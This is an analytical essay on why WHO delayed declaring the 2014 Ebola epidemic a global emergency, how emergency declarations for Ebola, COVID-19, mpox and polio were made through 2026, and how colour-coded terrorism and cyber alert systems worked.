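Warnings had reached Geneva well before that. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote that his colleagues were seeing only "the tip of an iceberg". He asked for half a dozen experienced responders under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Pierre Formenty, a senior Ebola specialist sent to Guinea by WHO, reported that patients with no known link to other cases were turning up all over the capital, Conakry, and concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

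On 4 June the scientist Lucien Manga told Sylvie Briand, the head of WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency. Briand answered the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She preferred "other diplomatic means for now". On 10 June she, Keiji Fukuda and others wrote in a memo to Chan that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They added that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

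The officials had three main worries about declaring an emergency. The first was economic. Briand told AP that for a developing country a declaration is "sort of a death warrant". The second was the hajj in October, because further Saudi travel restrictions would have been a political problem for the government of Guinea, an overwhelmingly Muslim country. The third was keeping Guinea's cooperation, as relations were already poor. Guinea's health ministry was sharing only confirmed cases, which Formenty thought was meant to reassure foreigners working in the mines. The ministry had also publicly criticised WHO for publishing different figures. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had ever hidden the scale of the outbreak.

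WHO denied that politics had affected the timing. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 June memo, in which the objection to a declaration was how governments would react to it. However, AP published only extracts, and Briand also argued that a declaration would do nothing against the virus.

The fear of restrictions was well founded. After the declaration, more than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of WHO's members, restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had advised. The restrictions hurt the economies of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and kept out staff and supplies. Delaying the declaration did not spare these countries the restrictions, which they faced along with a much larger epidemic.

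### The two main reviews

Chan conceded in December 2014 that WHO had been slow and that, with hindsight, it could have mounted "a much, much more robust response" (Larson, 2014). In early 2015, at the request of WHO's executive board, she appointed an outside panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB. In its first report, WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), the panel wrote that it still could not tell why the warnings of May to July had not led to an adequate response.

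The final report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, published in July 2015, calls the delays in declaring a PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable". Experienced staff had sent warnings from the field, but senior leaders either never saw them or did not understand them. WHO's culture discouraged staff from arguing with their superiors and discouraged everyone from challenging governments. Leaders seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough. The panel also blamed bad data, initial denial by national authorities, worries about trade, and the lack of any alert level below a PHEIC.

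Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine convened the second panel, 19 experts chosen without WHO's involvement. One of them, Ashish Jha, called the delay in sounding the alarm WHO's "most egregious failure", because people there knew by spring that the outbreak was getting out of control. The Irish Times' *WHO criticised over delayed Ebola response* quotes the panel's finding of "failures in both technical judgment and political leadership". *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) sets out the panel's proposal to let a standing committee, protected from political pressure, declare emergencies. Such a committee might have overruled the memo of 10 June, but it would have been less useful in May, when the problem was misleading data.

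*The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that four review panels all thought WHO's slowness had helped the outbreak escape control. But the panels drew on much the same evidence, and they all knew how the epidemic had turned out. David Heymann, a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks who sat on the Harvard-London panel, had told a meeting in May 2014 that with proper hygiene and nursing Ebola was "too virulent to sustain its transmission". Honigsbaum gives several such examples from outside WHO.

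### How early could Chan have declared?

Some critics think Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, should have acted at once. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak met the legal criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in March. It probably did, since Liberia confirmed its first cases that month. But the criteria are loose, and WHO was tracking some 800 outbreaks a year. About two dozen earlier Ebola outbreaks had infected roughly 2,200 people in total, and all had died out. Cases in a capital city and deaths among health workers were bad signs. But an expert in March could still reasonably have expected this outbreak to end like the others, and case numbers were falling in May.

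By 10 June that expectation had proved wrong. The outbreak was the largest on record, it had revived after seeming to end, and Briand and Fukuda thought three more countries might soon have cases. The Harvard-London panel put the epidemic's cost at several billion dollars at least. Suppose an early declaration would have avoided $2 billion of that, but cost the region $200 million in lost trade and travel. The cost-loss rule then favours declaring if the chance of a runaway epidemic exceeds 10 percent. The $2 billion and $200 million are guesses, but the officials who wrote that memo are very unlikely to have put the chance below 10 percent. The true threshold was probably lower, because the restrictions they feared were likely to come anyway if the epidemic grew.

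Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, objects to the Stocking panel's claim that the rules left Chan only a binary choice. She could have convened the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency, as she did nine times over MERS, a respiratory disease found mostly in the Arabian peninsula. Those meetings kept MERS in the news and produced advice for governments. The June memo advised against holding a meeting on Ebola because it would send a signal.

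What WHO knew would therefore have justified an alert in the second week of June, so the avoidable delay was about two months. In an interview reported by Government Technology, Peter Piot, who helped discover the virus and co-chaired the Harvard-London panel, complained of a five-month delay. That count includes the spring, when the case for a declaration was much weaker.

### Did the criticism of 2009 make WHO timid?

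A popular explanation for the late declaration is that WHO kept quiet about Ebola because it had been criticized over its 2009 swine flu alarm. If so, that false alarm helped delay the alarm in 2014.

The best evidence is a line in the Stocking panel's final report that lists the earlier criticism among the causes of the delay. The panel had met senior WHO staff, so it may have heard this from people who took part, but it quotes no one. *Learning from Ebola Virus* connects the relaxed mood in Geneva with the old accusation that Chan was alarmist. She and Fukuda had both had to defend the 2009 declaration in public.

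In the passages that AP published, though, the officials wrote about governments, economies and the hajj, and never mentioned 2009. That isn't conclusive, because people seldom put in writing that they are afraid of being criticised. Chan's declaration of a PHEIC over the spread of polio in May 2014, when the Ebola outbreak was already under way, is better evidence against the theory. Polio was an easier case, since WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate it and had a vaccine, but a Director-General who had simply lost her nerve would not have declared that emergency either.

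WHO's deference to governments also long predates swine flu. In 1970, member states rebuked its Director-General, Marcolino Candau, for reporting a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the country's government had not notified to WHO.

The events of 2009 may have affected the Ebola response more by changing WHO's procedures than by making officials fearful. Honigsbaum argues that the system WHO built afterwards for grading emergencies helped push Ebola down its list of priorities, at a time when specialists had come to see the virus as a rare and manageable tropical disease. His account explains WHO's response in the spring better than it explains why WHO did not declare an emergency in June, when the outbreak no longer looked manageable and officials were considering a specific proposal to declare one.

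Other explanations also account poorly for WHO's decision not to declare an emergency in June. Member states had cut WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises by 51 percent for 2014 and 2015, and one department central to emergencies had shrunk from 90 people to 36. On 2 June the scientist Stéphane Hugonnet warned a meeting in Geneva that WHO was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The cuts help explain why WHO sent too few good people, but they are a weaker explanation for not convening an emergency committee, which meets by telephone and costs very little. Many reviewers blame WHO's six regional offices, which run largely independently of headquarters. The Africa office did perform badly in several ways, but in June its senior staff wanted to declare an emergency and Geneva refused. The reasons officials gave at the time remain the best-supported explanation for the decision.

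### What 48 days cost

If cases double every D days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/D). The declaration on 8 August came 48 days after MSF's warning on 21 June. With a doubling time of 24 days, cases double twice in that period and so rise fourfold.

In September 2014 a team of WHO epidemiologists published estimates that cases were doubling about every 16 days in Guinea, 24 in Liberia and 30 in Sierra Leone. At those rates, over 48 days cases would grow eightfold in Guinea, fourfold in Liberia and about threefold in Sierra Leone.

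The regional counts give a similar answer. Cases rose from 528 on 17 June to almost 1,800 on 8 August, a factor of 3.4 in 52 days, which implies a doubling time of 29 days. That estimate is too long, because the June total includes about 290 cases from before 28 May, most of them from a first wave that had faded. Without those cases, the count rose from about 240 to 1,510, which implies a doubling time of about 20 days. But starting a count from zero partway through an epidemic exaggerates its early growth, so the true doubling time is between 20 and 29 days.

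Growth continued at about this pace after the declaration. Cases tripled by 18 September, a doubling time of 26 days. The doubling time then lengthened to 36 days by mid-October. If cases had kept doubling every 24 days from 18 September, there would have been about 260,000 by the end of January. The CDC's worst case, which assumed no further help, was 550,000 or more. The final total was under 29,000, so the formula fits the summer of 2014 well but predicts far too many cases for the following winter.

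If an alert on 21 June had brought the whole response forward by 48 days, and the epidemic had then run the same course from a quarter of the size, it would have infected about 7,000 people and killed about 2,800. On these assumptions, the delay led to roughly 8,000 deaths. This figure is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that help would have followed an earlier alarm just as quickly.

### How early an alert has to come

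The same arithmetic shows how late a warning body can leave an alert. Suppose that a response takes T days to have any effect and can then cope with K patients at once. If there are N patients on the day of the alert, there will be N × 2^(T/D) when the response is ready. That number must not exceed K, so the alert must come while N is no larger than

K / 2^(T/D).

The United States promised more than a dozen field hospitals with 100 beds each, which puts K at about 1,200 patients. American marines were still arriving in Liberia on 9 October, 62 days after the declaration, so a T of 72 days is if anything optimistic. With a doubling time of 24 days, the number of patients grows eightfold in 72 days, so the alert has to come when there are 150 patients.

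By late July the three countries were reporting more than 250 new cases a week. If each patient needed a bed for two weeks, at least 500 patients needed beds when Chan made the declaration, and 72 days of unchecked growth would have raised that number to 4,000. By the same calculation, the number had passed 150 in late June.

An alert threshold of 150 simultaneous patients would also have caused few or no false alarms, because earlier Ebola outbreaks had infected about 90 people on average over their whole course.

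The rule's threshold depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows well early in an outbreak. It falls to about 50 patients with Guinea's doubling time of 16 days and rises to about 230 with Sierra Leone's 30 days. A cautious body would plan for the faster growth and accept some extra false alarms.

Preparation makes the choice easier. If trained staff and money had been on standby and T had been 36 days, Chan could have waited until there were about 420 patients, which would have given her weeks more evidence. WHO had no core emergency fund in 2014. Reviewers had proposed a $100 million fund after the 2009 pandemic, but WHO's members had not paid for it.

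A country with a weak health system has a small K of its own, so outbreaks there outgrow local capacity early. Honigsbaum reports that in mid-June two or three people in Kenema, in eastern Sierra Leone, were trying to monitor 300 contacts of patients every day. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that the need for outside help should be a primary condition for declaring a PHEIC. The regulations mention this need, but officials gave more weight to the current number of cases. The lead-time rule supports the proposal, because a case count that is harmless in one country can already be too high in another.

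### A declaration brings no beds

WHO argued in its defence that critics confused a declaration with a response. A PHEIC is a legal step that brings no beds, staff or money, and WHO pointed out that it had started sending people in March. By 7 May it had deployed 113 experts, compared with the two to five typically sent to earlier Ebola outbreaks. Bruce Aylward, who led its Ebola response, said a declaration was supposed to make the world send people and money, but the world had restricted travel instead. According to KSL's *Panel calls for change at WHO after slow response to Ebola*, he could not say whether an earlier declaration would have made a difference.

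Events in the weeks after 8 August partly support his view. President Obama announced the deployment of up to 3,000 troops on 16 September, 39 days after the declaration, by which time cases had nearly tripled. The UN set up a special Ebola mission three days later. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes this mobilisation to the realisation that the virus could easily spread beyond Africa. Sawyer's flight to Lagos and the evacuation of two infected American missionaries in early August had made that danger vivid, and would have done so without a PHEIC. The CDC had already activated its emergency centre a month before the declaration, and the World Bank had pledged $200 million on 4 August.

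A PHEIC is also not necessary where the response is good. In August 2014 a separate Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who had fought the disease there for decades, sent local teams to win people's trust and arrange safe burials. The outbreak ended within three months, after 66 cases.

But Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had no such teams and needed outside help, which a PHEIC is meant to attract. WHO staff internally described a declaration as something that "mobilizes foreign aid and action". The Stocking panel found that the August declaration did mobilise resources, despite the restrictions that came with it, and that WHO activated its emergency procedures late because it declared late. A June declaration would probably have had a weaker effect, because there was no case in Lagos or Atlanta to frighten richer countries. It might have brought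 the response forward by 12 days instead of 48. With a doubling time of 24 days, that would still have made the epidemic about 30 percent smaller and saved some 3,000 lives.

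## WHO's emergency decisions since 2014 and the search for a middle level

In June 2014 the officials who advised Chan had only one formal alarm for Ebola, and they thought sounding it would do more harm than good. A year later the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, proposed that WHO add an intermediate alert, which would engage other countries and convene the Emergency Committee earlier.

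Stocking told the Canadian Medical Association Journal (CMAJ, 2015) that a PHEIC was "very much a yes or no thing", and that waiting for one meant acting too late. According to the same report, MSF had also pushed for an intermediate alert. Its president, Joanne Liu, said the world would always "wait for the catastrophe to happen" unless something triggered a response before a PHEIC. She also complained that a country reporting cholera becomes a pariah in its region.

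A committee led by the French physician Didier Houssin took up the idea. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), describes an apparent standstill before a declaration, in which governments either wait for guidance or issue advice that may contradict WHO's. The committee proposed an "International Public Health Alert" for risks that needed specific follow-up but were not yet a PHEIC. It also wanted a standing group of advisers to review WHO's risk assessments regularly. But it opposed amending the regulations, so the new alert would have had little legal weight. WHO never introduced it.

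WHO did have a graded scale of emergencies for its own staff. Chan raised Ebola to Grade 3, the highest level, on 26 July 2014, 13 days before she declared the PHEIC. At that grade, WHO commits its people and money but makes no requests of governments.

### Help and travel bans

An intermediate alert is useful only if its ratio of help to harm is higher than a PHEIC's. Suppose that a PHEIC brings help costing 1 and travel bans costing 9, and that the help avoids a loss of 50 if the outbreak would otherwise run out of control. The total cost is 10, so under the cost-loss rule a PHEIC is worth declaring when the chance of a runaway outbreak exceeds 20 percent. An intermediate alert that brought the same help without the bans would be worth issuing above 2 percent. But one that brought half the help and half the bans would cost 5 and avoid a loss of 25, so its threshold would also be 20 percent.

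The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence on how governments behave. In November 2021 South African scientists reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. Britain announced its restrictions before WHO had classified the variant. Governments evidently don't need an official alarm to close their borders, so a lower alert level would not protect a country from bans, though it might not cause many more.

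In *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues worry more that outbreaks would stall at amber. They argue that governments would press WHO even harder not to move an outbreak from amber to red, and that everyone else would come to see amber as normal. Their best example is Somalia in 2011, where humanitarian agencies used a five-phase scale of food insecurity. The lower phases prompted little action before the United Nations declared a famine in July. By later estimates, about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration.

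The Somali case shows that a scale can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that a single alarm would have come sooner. In 2014 WHO delayed its alarm for two months even though it had no lower level to use instead. A middle level does net harm only if delaying the full alarm does more harm than the early warning does good.

Wenham and colleagues also point out that officials need data to tell one level from the next, and good data are scarce early in an outbreak. In 2020, some specialists proposed defining three levels of PHEIC by how far a disease had spread, from a risky outbreak in one country to large clusters in several. That would have made the levels easier to apply, but it would have repeated the mistake of the 2009 influenza phases, which ignored severity.

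### The record from 2018 to 2024

Tedros succeeded Chan in 2017 and could declare only a PHEIC until 2025. The table gives the approximate counts available at each meeting, and some counts include unconfirmed cases.

| Date | Event | Cases | Committee's advice | PHEIC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2018** | Ebola, DR Congo | 220 | Against | No |
| **April 2019** | Ebola, DR Congo | 1,200 | Against | No |
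| **June 2019** | Ebola, DR Congo | 2,100 | Against | No |
| **July 2019** | Ebola, DR Congo | 2,500 | In favour | Yes |
| **22–23 January 2020** | COVID-19 | 580 | Divided | No |
| **30 January 2020** | COVID-19 | 7,800 | Almost unanimously in favour | Yes |
| **June 2022** | Mpox | 3,000 | Against | No |
| **July 2022** | Mpox | 14,500 | Nine against, six in favour | Yes |
| **August 2024** | Mpox | 15,600 in DR Congo that year | Unanimously in favour | Yes |

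### Ebola in eastern Congo

The Congolese government announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu in August 2018. Armed groups were fighting in the area, but responders had an effective vaccine, which responders in West Africa had lacked for most of the epidemic there. When WHO's emergency committee first met in October, the virus had not crossed a border. By April 2019, the outbreak had become the second largest on record and attackers had forced treatment centres to close, but the virus still had not spread to another country.

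In June three infected members of one family were found to have travelled to Uganda. The committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but advised against a PHEIC for the third time. Preben Aavitsland, who chaired the meeting, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. He had sat on Houssin's committee, which had proposed the intermediate alert three years earlier.

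His argument follows the logic of the cost-loss rule, but the legal definition of a PHEIC does not include whether a declaration would help. Mullen, Potter and colleagues, in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, studied nine events that WHO had considered for a PHEIC and found that committees applied the criteria inconsistently. This makes the threshold hard to predict, because an outsider must guess both how serious the committee thinks the outbreak is and how it expects governments to react.

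On 14 July a laboratory confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border. Three days later the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared a PHEIC, although total cases had grown by only about a fifth since June. A week after the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response, which the committee had complained was short of money. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Rwanda briefly closed the border at Goma. So the declaration did bring the money and some of the restrictions, although the World Bank may have been preparing its grant anyway.

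The refusal in October was reasonable, given the vaccine and the small number of cases. The refusal in April is harder to defend. Cases had kept doubling about every 72 days for six months despite the vaccine, though this was much slower than in Liberia in 2014. About 1,300 more people fell ill between the April meeting and the declaration. An earlier PHEIC would not have prevented most of these cases, since violence and distrust were the main obstacles, but more money in April could have paid for more vaccination teams.

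The single alarm was also hard to turn off. By February 2020 WHO had lowered its estimate of the national and regional risk. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the committee kept the PHEIC partly because it feared that people would lose focus if the PHEIC ended. Tedros ended it on 26 June 2020. A lower alert level might have let him downgrade the emergency earlier without implying that the danger was over.

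### COVID-19

Houssin chaired the committee that met on 22 January 2020. Chinese officials had confirmed two days earlier that the new coronavirus spread between people. By 23 January WHO knew of about 580 cases, ten of them outside China, and 17 deaths. About a quarter of the patients were severely ill, and the Chinese government had just closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

Houssin said that the members were split almost evenly. Those who thought it too early for a PHEIC pointed to the small number of cases abroad and to China's efforts to control the outbreak. Several also objected to having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. Tedros held off on declaring a PHEIC, calling the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

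A week later there were 7,800 cases, including 83 in 18 other countries, and the virus had spread from person to person in at least three of those countries. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January. He said his main reason was the risk to countries with weaker health systems, not the situation in China. Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* reports that he also called for a "yellow light" between red and green.

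WHO should have declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 23 January 2020. The virus was killing people, had no vaccine or treatment, and had already reached several countries. If a pandemic would cost even 100 times as much as the precautions, a 1 percent chance of one was enough to justify them, and few committee members can have thought a pandemic less likely than that. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, also concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

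The week's delay mattered less than governments' inaction afterward. Early estimates had cases doubling about once a week, so the epidemic roughly doubled while the committee waited. Most governments then did little for all of February, which the Independent Panel called a lost month. They began to act in March, around the time Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. Wenham and colleagues note that the word had no legal significance, yet the public took it as a higher level of alarm.

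An intermediate alert would probably not have moved governments that ignored the highest one. WHO had in effect already given them an intermediate alert, since it publishes graded risk assessments and on 23 January judged the global risk to be high. But people followed these assessments too loosely for them to be much of an alarm. For three days WHO's own situation reports mistakenly gave the level as "moderate", which WHO later corrected in a footnote.

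### Mpox

Mpox, a relative of smallpox, had long circulated in Central and West Africa. In May 2022 it began to spread in Europe and the Americas, mainly among men who have sex with men. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June, when there were about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. By its second meeting in July there were more than 14,000 cases, but nine of the 15 members still opposed a PHEIC.

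The majority argued that few patients became severely ill, that the virus had not spread widely beyond one group, and that a declaration could increase stigma against gay men. The minority answered that cases were still rising and that the outbreak met the definition. On 23 July, Tedros sided with the minority and declared a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

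Cases worldwide peaked in August. The declaration can explain little of the decline that followed, because vaccination had begun and many men had changed their behaviour before Tedros made it. He still had good reasons to make it, given the evidence in July. Cases had grown about fivefold in a month, vaccine existed but was scarce, and the main harm from a false alarm was stigma, which health agencies could reduce by working with gay organisations.

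CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency* reports that Tedros ended the PHEIC in May 2023 on the committee's advice, citing steady progress. That year the Democratic Republic of the Congo counted more than 14,000 suspected cases, then a record. The PHEIC had tracked the outbreak in richer countries, and a single global alarm could not show that the danger was falling in one region and rising in another.

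In 2024 a new strain of mpox spread from the Congo to Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, which had not reported the disease before. The Congo had recorded more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year. On 13 August the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared a continental emergency. WHO's committee met the next day and unanimously advised declaring a PHEIC, which Tedros did within hours.

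Africa CDC had thus created the regional level that some reformers wanted. Wenham and colleagues had warned that such an alert would give distant countries a false sense of security and keep money away, because most of it is outside the affected region. The 2024 declarations came too close together to test that. The continental alert did prove useful at the end, when Tedros lifted the PHEIC on 5 September 2025 as cases levelled off or fell in the worst-hit areas. Africa's alert stayed in force, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ends International Emergency Declaration for Mpox* (2025).

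### A new level at the top

Governments responded to COVID-19 by amending the International Health Regulations to add a level above the PHEIC. According to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and bind 182 of the 196 countries party to the regulations. The United States had rejected them that July.

A pandemic emergency must first qualify as a PHEIC, and it must require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. The other criteria concern spread, health systems and disruption, and a high risk of meeting them is enough, so the Director-General can declare one before hospitals are full. COVID-19 might have met this test in January 2020, but only if the committee had been willing to rely on a forecast.

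Under the regulations, the new level triggers few actions that a PHEIC does not. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to change this. Under its planned scheme for sharing virus samples, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, tests and drugs available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. Declaring one would then commit supplies, as declaring phase 6 did in 2009, but unlike phase 6, the definition of a pandemic emergency includes the burden of disease.

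### Why there is no level below

The proposal for a lower level came close to adoption twice. In November 2020 Lothar Wieler, who chaired a review of how the regulations had worked during COVID-19, told governments that the idea needed clear examination. The following spring his committee decided against it. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*, the committee instead recommended that WHO publish its rapid risk assessments more assertively, either in its existing bulletins or in a new "World Alert and Response Notice". The notice would tell countries how to keep an event from becoming a global crisis.

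In January 2022, the United States proposed an amendment to add an intermediate alert. By early 2024, the negotiators' draft contained an "early action alert", which the Director-General could use to send information and non-binding advice about an event that was not a PHEIC. Governments left it out of the text they adopted that June.

The negotiators worked largely in private, so their reasons are uncertain, but the most likely one is that the alert would have added little. WHO can already publish information and advice at any time, and the draft tied no money or duties to the new label. Wenham and colleagues had made a similar point about the PHEIC itself. They proposed linking it directly to funding or to mandatory meetings of bodies such as the UN Security Council, but governments were more willing to argue over the names of levels than to accept automatic obligations.

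### The new rules in use

PHEICs for mpox, polio and Ebola were in force at some point in 2025 and 2026. The mpox PHEIC ended two weeks before the new rules took effect. The polio PHEIC dates from 5 May 2014, and the committee reviews it about every three months. The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reports another extension in August 2026 and a finding that polio was not a pandemic emergency. After 12 years, the PHEIC gives governments little new information, though it still supports vaccination rules for travellers from affected countries.

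Tedros made the first new declaration under the amended rules on 17 May 2026, for Ebola. He acted on about 250 mostly unconfirmed cases, whereas in 2019 he had waited until there were 2,500 in much the same part of the Congo. The situations differed, because responders had no approved vaccine in 2026. Still, the contrast shows that a Director-General can lower the threshold for a yes-or-no alarm without adding a new alert level. But the threshold then depends heavily on who holds the office and which criticism they remember.

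Tedros found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* describes the PHEIC as WHO's second-highest level of alert and says the committee estimated the risk to be high in the region and low worldwide. In that sense the PHEIC has become the middle level. This may make it easier to declare, but governments far from an outbreak may also take it less seriously now that there is a higher level.

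By 22 August the Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a bulletin from a European society of infectious-disease specialists. The committee met that month and called the epidemic's growth a grave concern, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that it again advised against declaring a pandemic emergency. It supported keeping the PHEIC in November. The alert level has stayed the same since May, while the number of confirmed cases has grown more than a thousandfold. An epidemic concentrated in one country can become far worse without meeting the definition of a pandemic emergency, which requires wide spread across several countries.

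Uganda, under the same alert, had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths before its outbreak ended on 27 August. In the Congo, insecurity kept responders out of many areas, and WHO reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in three weeks of October and November occurred outside treatment centres.

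## Colour-coded alert levels for terrorism and cyber threats

WHO's member states never agreed on an alert level below a full emergency. The United States had several such levels for terrorism and eventually abolished them. From March 2002 to April 2011, its Homeland Security Advisory System used five colours to grade the risk of an attack, but the national level was only ever at two of them.

### The Homeland Security colours

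President George W. Bush created the system six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) soon took it over. The table gives some of the recommended actions for each colour, from a list carried by Fox News.

| Colour | Risk of attack | Examples of recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Low | Train staff and rehearse plans |
| **Blue** | General | Check communications and review emergency procedures |
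| **Yellow** | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely |
| **Orange** | High | Take extra precautions at public events |
| **Red** | Severe | Close public buildings and restrict transport |

No public document specified what evidence justified each colour. In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen point out that an American counter-terrorism plan of January 2001 had described in detail the intelligence needed for each level. The colours also combined the probability of an attack with its severity. The American Psychological Association objected in 2002 that officials could not use one colour to express a low chance of a very severe attack.

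The system started at yellow, and according to KVIA it never went lower. DHS recorded eight increases.

| Raised | Where | Stated reason | Days until lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 September 2002** | Nationwide | A captured al-Qaeda operative's warnings about the anniversary | 14 |
| **7 February 2003** | Nationwide | Reports of plans against hotels and apartment blocks | 20 |
| **17 March 2003** | Nationwide | The coming war in Iraq | 30 |
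| **20 May 2003** | Nationwide | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco | 10 |
| **21 December 2003** | Nationwide | More threat reports before the holidays | 19 |
| **1 August 2004** | Finance in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets | 101 |
| **7 July 2005** | Mass transit | Bombings in London that day | 36 |
| **10 August 2006** | Aviation | A plot to bomb flights from Britain | About 1,700 |

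The last increase put flights from Britain on red for three days, the only time red was used. All other flights went to orange and stayed there until the system ended.

None of the attacks on American soil that these alerts warned of took place. Extra security may have deterred some, but Shapiro and Cohen found that no alert had ended because police broke up a terrorist cell, and only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests.

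In March 2003 the United States Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security because of the nationwide alert and the war. At that rate, an average nationwide orange alert of 19 days cost $190 million. If an attack would cost $10 billion and the extra security were certain to stop it, the cost-loss rule would justify the alert at a 1.9 percent chance of an attack. But police who have been told only to be careful everywhere might stop one attack in 20. The avoidable loss would then be $500 million, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 38 percent. Specific information lowers this threshold, because police can guard fewer places and guard them better.

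### Why the colours lost credibility

Officials often had too little information to act on. The Transparency Policy Project describes a 2004 survey by Congress's audit office in which 16 of 24 federal agencies had learned of a change in level from the media before DHS told them. The agencies also reported that moving from yellow to orange changed little because they always kept security high. The alerts gave the public even less to do. In a 2003 poll, 73 percent of Americans could name the current level, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (Schneier, 2009) that alerts are ineffective if they spread dread without giving people anything to do.

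By August 2004, about 40 percent of Americans also believed that increases in the alert level were at least partly political. The best evidence of political influence concerns the move from orange to yellow on 27 February 2003. The official explanation mentioned the end of the hajj, but an anonymous official told the press that the administration wanted room to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red. Warnings about terrorism raised Bush's approval rating by nearly three points on average, which shows a motive for false alarms but not that anyone acted on it. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later said that others had sometimes pressed for an increase and his department had questioned whether their reasons justified one.

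DHS also broke its own rule, set in September 2003, that it would raise the level only on detailed, credible evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. After the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit while stating that it had no such evidence. Australia, which had a four-level public scale based on probability alone, left its level unchanged.

In 2009 a task force of security experts and local officials reviewed the system. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force's *Six Major Themes* describes public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for governments and companies, which had written detailed plans for each level. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but they agreed the level rose more easily than it fell. They wanted blue as the normal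 state, three levels instead of five, and an automatic return to blue within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping the level higher.

Under that stand-down rule, DHS would have had to justify extending six of the eight alerts, since only two ended within 15 days. It would have had to renew one of the six, the aviation alert, more than 100 times at 15-day intervals.

### Expiry dates and their limits

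DHS replaced the colours in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. LAist quoted Janet Napolitano, then the Secretary, as saying "We've been 'orange' since 2006". The new system had two alerts, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and impending. Each alert was to describe the threat and recommend steps to take. Salisbury University's *Homeland Security* explains that DHS could limit an alert to the police or the industry concerned, and that every alert would have an end date. The Secretary could extend an alert but had to announce the change.

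The threshold for these alerts was so high that DHS issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it therefore added a lower level, the bulletin, for general threats. Bulletins also expire, but DHS kept issuing new ones. In November 2017 it replaced a bulletin from May with another, valid for six months, in which it described "a generational fight" against terrorism. When officials expect a danger to last a generation, an expiry date cannot end the warning and only makes them restate their reasons for it, as WHO's polio committee has done every few months since 2014.

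### The MS-ISAC level

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) helps American state, local, tribal and territorial governments defend their computer systems. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. MS-ISAC has a cyber alert level with the same five colours, which it used to set with a formula:

severity = (criticality + lethality) − (system countermeasures + network countermeasures)

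Each term ran from 1 to 5. Criticality measured the importance of the target, from a home computer to a core router. Lethality measured how much access an attacker could gain and whether a working method of attack existed. The countermeasures were the defences on the machine, such as security updates, and around it, such as firewalls. Totals from −8 to −5 meant green, −4 to −2 blue, −1 to +2 yellow, +3 to +5 orange, and +6 to +8 red.

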